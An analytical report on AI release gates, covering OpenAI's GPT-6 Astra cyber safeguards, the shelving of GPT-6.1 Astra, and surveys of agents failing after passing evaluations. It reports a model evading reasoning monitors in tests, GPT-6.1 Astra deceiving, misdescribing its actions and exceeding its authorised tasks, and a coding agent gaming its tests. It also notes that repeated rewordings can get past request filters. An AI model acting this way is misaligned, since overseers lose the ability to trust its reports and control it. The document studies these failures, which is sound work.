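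Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability. A perfect score is good evidence that a model has reached a threshold, but it can't show how far past the threshold the model is, or whether a successor that also scores 100% is more dangerous.

OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing. According to Help Net Security, some of Astra's training and testing already met the new security standards, but a significant number of tasks stayed paused until staff moved them to stricter environments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists other restrictions, such as encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring its tool-use sessions. Because the framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, OpenAI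 apparently set the standard after it built the model. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the standard was demanding or was chosen because Astra could meet it.

OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But in tests where it was usually told to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes get past the monitors that read its reasoning. If later models did this without being told to, OpenAI would lose one of its ways of checking conduct at all its other gates.

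OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with different permissions for different users.

| Users | Access at or soon after release | Cyber functions |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of trusted testers | Yes | The strongest functions |
| Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for trusted users | From 3 September | Defensive work, with more complex work promised later |
| Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers | In the following days | Defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses, but not writing programs that exploit them |

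Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. A head start of a few days helps a company that can repair its software in an afternoon, but not one that needs a month. The limits on what the model can do matter more for the slower company, because they continue after the general release.

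OpenAI has to judge both people and requests to enforce these permissions, because the owner of a program and an attacker may ask the same question about its weaknesses. A request filter is also a gate that people can attempt repeatedly. If it stops 99% of harmful requests and the attempts are independent, somebody who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The refund company or a laboratory could limit this risk by suspending an account after a few refusals.

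Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google also limit their most capable cyber configurations to vetted users. The practice is therefore spreading, but that doesn't show how often the vetting or the filters fail.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in October 2026, to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards in internal tests.

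Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always describe its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user. Rai attributes the decision to shelve the model to OpenAI but does not say who at the company made it.

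According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Jain also said the model had improved in other ways, including that it tended to avoid work less. This improvement may be connected to the failures, because a model that gives up less easily may also be slower to stop at the limits of its authority. OpenAI did not let the improvement offset the failures, so the two standards worked like the vetoes described earlier.

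This is the clearest of the four cases in which a gate stopped a product. OpenAI gave up a release that was only weeks away, shortly before its developer conference, so the decision probably had a commercial cost. But it has not published the standard the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly failed, whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests, or whether a less careful model that recognised the tests would have passed.

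Some headlines, such as *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), present the decision as final. OpenAI gave no new release date and seems not to have announced one since. It also warned that its review of how newer models had acted during testing might uncover more incidents. Shelving the public release does not by itself prevent internal use, where METR and the AI Futures essay would place the first gate.

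### What the cases leave out

Cases like these can show that a gate has a particular weakness, but not how often it works. Suppose one company tests 100 updates, of which ten are unfit, and its gate stops eight of them. Another company tests 20 updates, of which two are unfit, and its gate stops neither. Both companies have two public failures, although the first gate caught 80% of the unfit updates and the second caught none.

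The public record usually omits updates that passed a gate and caused no trouble. It may also omit updates that caused unnoticed harm or that a company quietly stopped. Good models that fail a gate are even harder to identify, because they are never put into use, where their behavior could show that the gate was wrong. Nobody knows, for this reason, whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done any harm.

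The developer also chooses most of the evidence. OpenAI wrote the accounts of the first two decisions and supplied most of the information about the others. Its admission that it overruled its testers is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. Its statement that the restored model caused no serious trouble calls for more caution because it depends on OpenAI's own monitor and definition of "serious". Lorica (2026) warns in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that most published results about agents in banks, utilities and other businesses also come from suppliers or the businesses themselves.

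All four cases concern OpenAI, partly because it published detailed accounts. A company that published nothing would look better here, so the cases are a poor basis for ranking laboratories. Regulators can sometimes demand evidence that a company would rather withhold, as California's DMV did with Cruise. Even without a regulator, a company could log every gate decision, including uneventful passes, and record what happened in the next 90 days. Outsiders could then calculate how often a pass preceded a failure.

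### VentureBeat's surveys

In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. It asked whether, in the past 12 months, their organisation had deployed an AI agent or language-model feature that passed internal evaluations but then caused a failure that affected customers. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports that half said yes, and a quarter said it had happened more than once.

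The 50% who said yes are a share of all respondents, although the report describes them as half of those that run evaluations. Another 36% said no, 8% ran no evaluations before deployment and 6% did not know, which brings the total to 100%. Among organisations that ran evaluations, about 54% therefore had a failure.

The later surveys used different groups of people, and their published results count failures in different ways.

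| Survey in 2026 | Respondents | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 50% of all organisations had a customer-facing failure after a pass, or about 54% of those that test |
| July | Not stated | Just under half had one |
| August | 140 | 61% of those that test had one |
| October | Not stated | 42% of those that test had a failure slip past testing, and about half of these failures reached customers |

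The July result comes from VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, and the August result comes from *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026). The rise from 54% in June to 61% in August could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

The October figures in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) suggest that roughly 21% of organisations that test had a failure that reached customers, compared with 61% in August. A real fall of 40 points is very unlikely, because the 12-month periods ending in August and October share ten months. The difference probably comes mostly from the wording or the respondents. Kota also gives the range across VentureBeat's surveys as 42% to 52%, which leaves out the August figure.

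A more basic weakness is that the surveys count organisations rather than releases. Suppose 2% of the releases that pass a company's tests later cause a failure. A company with one release a year has a 2% chance of answering yes, while one with 35 releases has a chance of about 51%. A survey result of 50% could therefore come from companies with many releases and gates whose passes are right 98% of the time, or from companies with few releases and very poor gates.

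The question also counts both an incorrect answer to one customer and a broken service as failures, and companies decided for themselves what counted as an internal evaluation. Respondents chose to take part, so they may have had more trouble with agents, or more interest in them, than other companies. VentureBeat calls the June survey a directional signal, not a precise measurement.

The surveys suggest why some passes turn out to be wrong. When VentureBeat asked in June what most reduced trust in automated evaluations, the most common answer, at 29%, was that they matched real outcomes poorly. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an extreme example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A programming agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the result passed its tests. The agent had found a pattern in the test data and made the program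 calculate each expected answer instead of storing any data. Nobody had written down that the database must store what users give it, and all the test data was predictable.

### Unreviewed changes and failures

VentureBeat also asks whether companies let agents put changes into live systems after automated tests alone. In August, 56% of companies that used autonomous agents either already allowed this for certain changes (32%) or were building towards it within a year. That combined share was down from 75% in July. More of the August respondents made the final decision on buying AI, but the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. The fall may be real among VentureBeat's readers, but both groups of respondents were self-selected, so it is weak evidence about companies in general.

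In October, the 24% of respondents that allowed unreviewed changes reported far more failures slipping past their tests. It is tempting to conclude that removing human review caused the failures, but several other explanations fit:

- These companies may simply release more. If 2% of releases fail whether or not a person reviews them, a company with ten releases has an 18% chance of at least one failure, and a company with 50 has a 64% chance.
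- The failures may have come first. The question covers 12 months, and VentureBeat's July report found that companies with a failure after a pass were the most likely to be removing people from the process.
- Companies with more automation may notice more failures. In June only 23% of organisations automatically checked whether their agents' answers were right in live use, while 51% monitored only whether the agents were working.
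- The group may be very small. If the October survey was about as large as August's, 24% is roughly 34 companies, and a percentage based on 34 answers can easily be 17 points off.

Human review could still prevent failures, and a company could test this by sending a random half of its low-risk changes to a reviewer and comparing the two halves' failure rates. If review cut the rate from 2% to 1%, the company would need about 2,300 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so most companies would have to pool their results.

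The same problem affects more encouraging figures. ITPro's *Want to deliver a successful agentic AI project?* cites a finding from the software company Databricks that businesses focusing heavily on evaluation put nearly six times as many AI projects into production as those that neglected it. Good evaluation may help, but a company with skilled staff and a large budget is likely to have both more tests and more projects.

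### Larger and more detailed surveys

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), 62% frequently use agents to work out why their systems broke, but more than half have no way to measure whether the agents are right. Without that measurement, they could not calculate a miss rate or apply a promotion rule based on one.

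The survey is much larger than VentureBeat's, and its sampling error would be only about two points if the respondents were a random sample. But it is mainly about monitoring rather than release gates, and Splunk benefits if companies worry about monitoring. Some of its answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the respondents, 58% said they could reliably catch a model inventing an answer. Some of them must also have said they could not measure whether their agents were right, unless the two questions went to different groups.

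Splunk's respondents seem to limit agents' authority by how easily staff can undo a mistake. They commonly let agents look for causes and adjust alerts, which staff can quickly reverse. They least often let agents write new code, and about a quarter never do. A survey by Dynatrace, another supplier, suggests that human approval is still normal. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) reports that people verify more than two-thirds of agents' decisions, although this figure does not measure how carefully they check.

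*Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) is a survey by the monitoring company Monte Carlo of 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. It found that 64% said their organisation had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared, and that 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. If an organisation cannot stop an agent quickly, a demotion rule is of little use in an emergency, even if the fault is noticed at once.

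Answers may also depend on who responds. In Monte Carlo's survey, 62% of leaders but only 52% of the people who build agents said they had automatic rollbacks or kill switches. With 165 builders and presumably about 95 leaders, chance could explain the gap. But if it is real, a survey that mostly reaches buyers and managers, as VentureBeat's tends to, will make controls look better than they are. A stronger survey would replace impressions with records of the pass mark, the date the company set it, the number of attempts and the failures after each pass.
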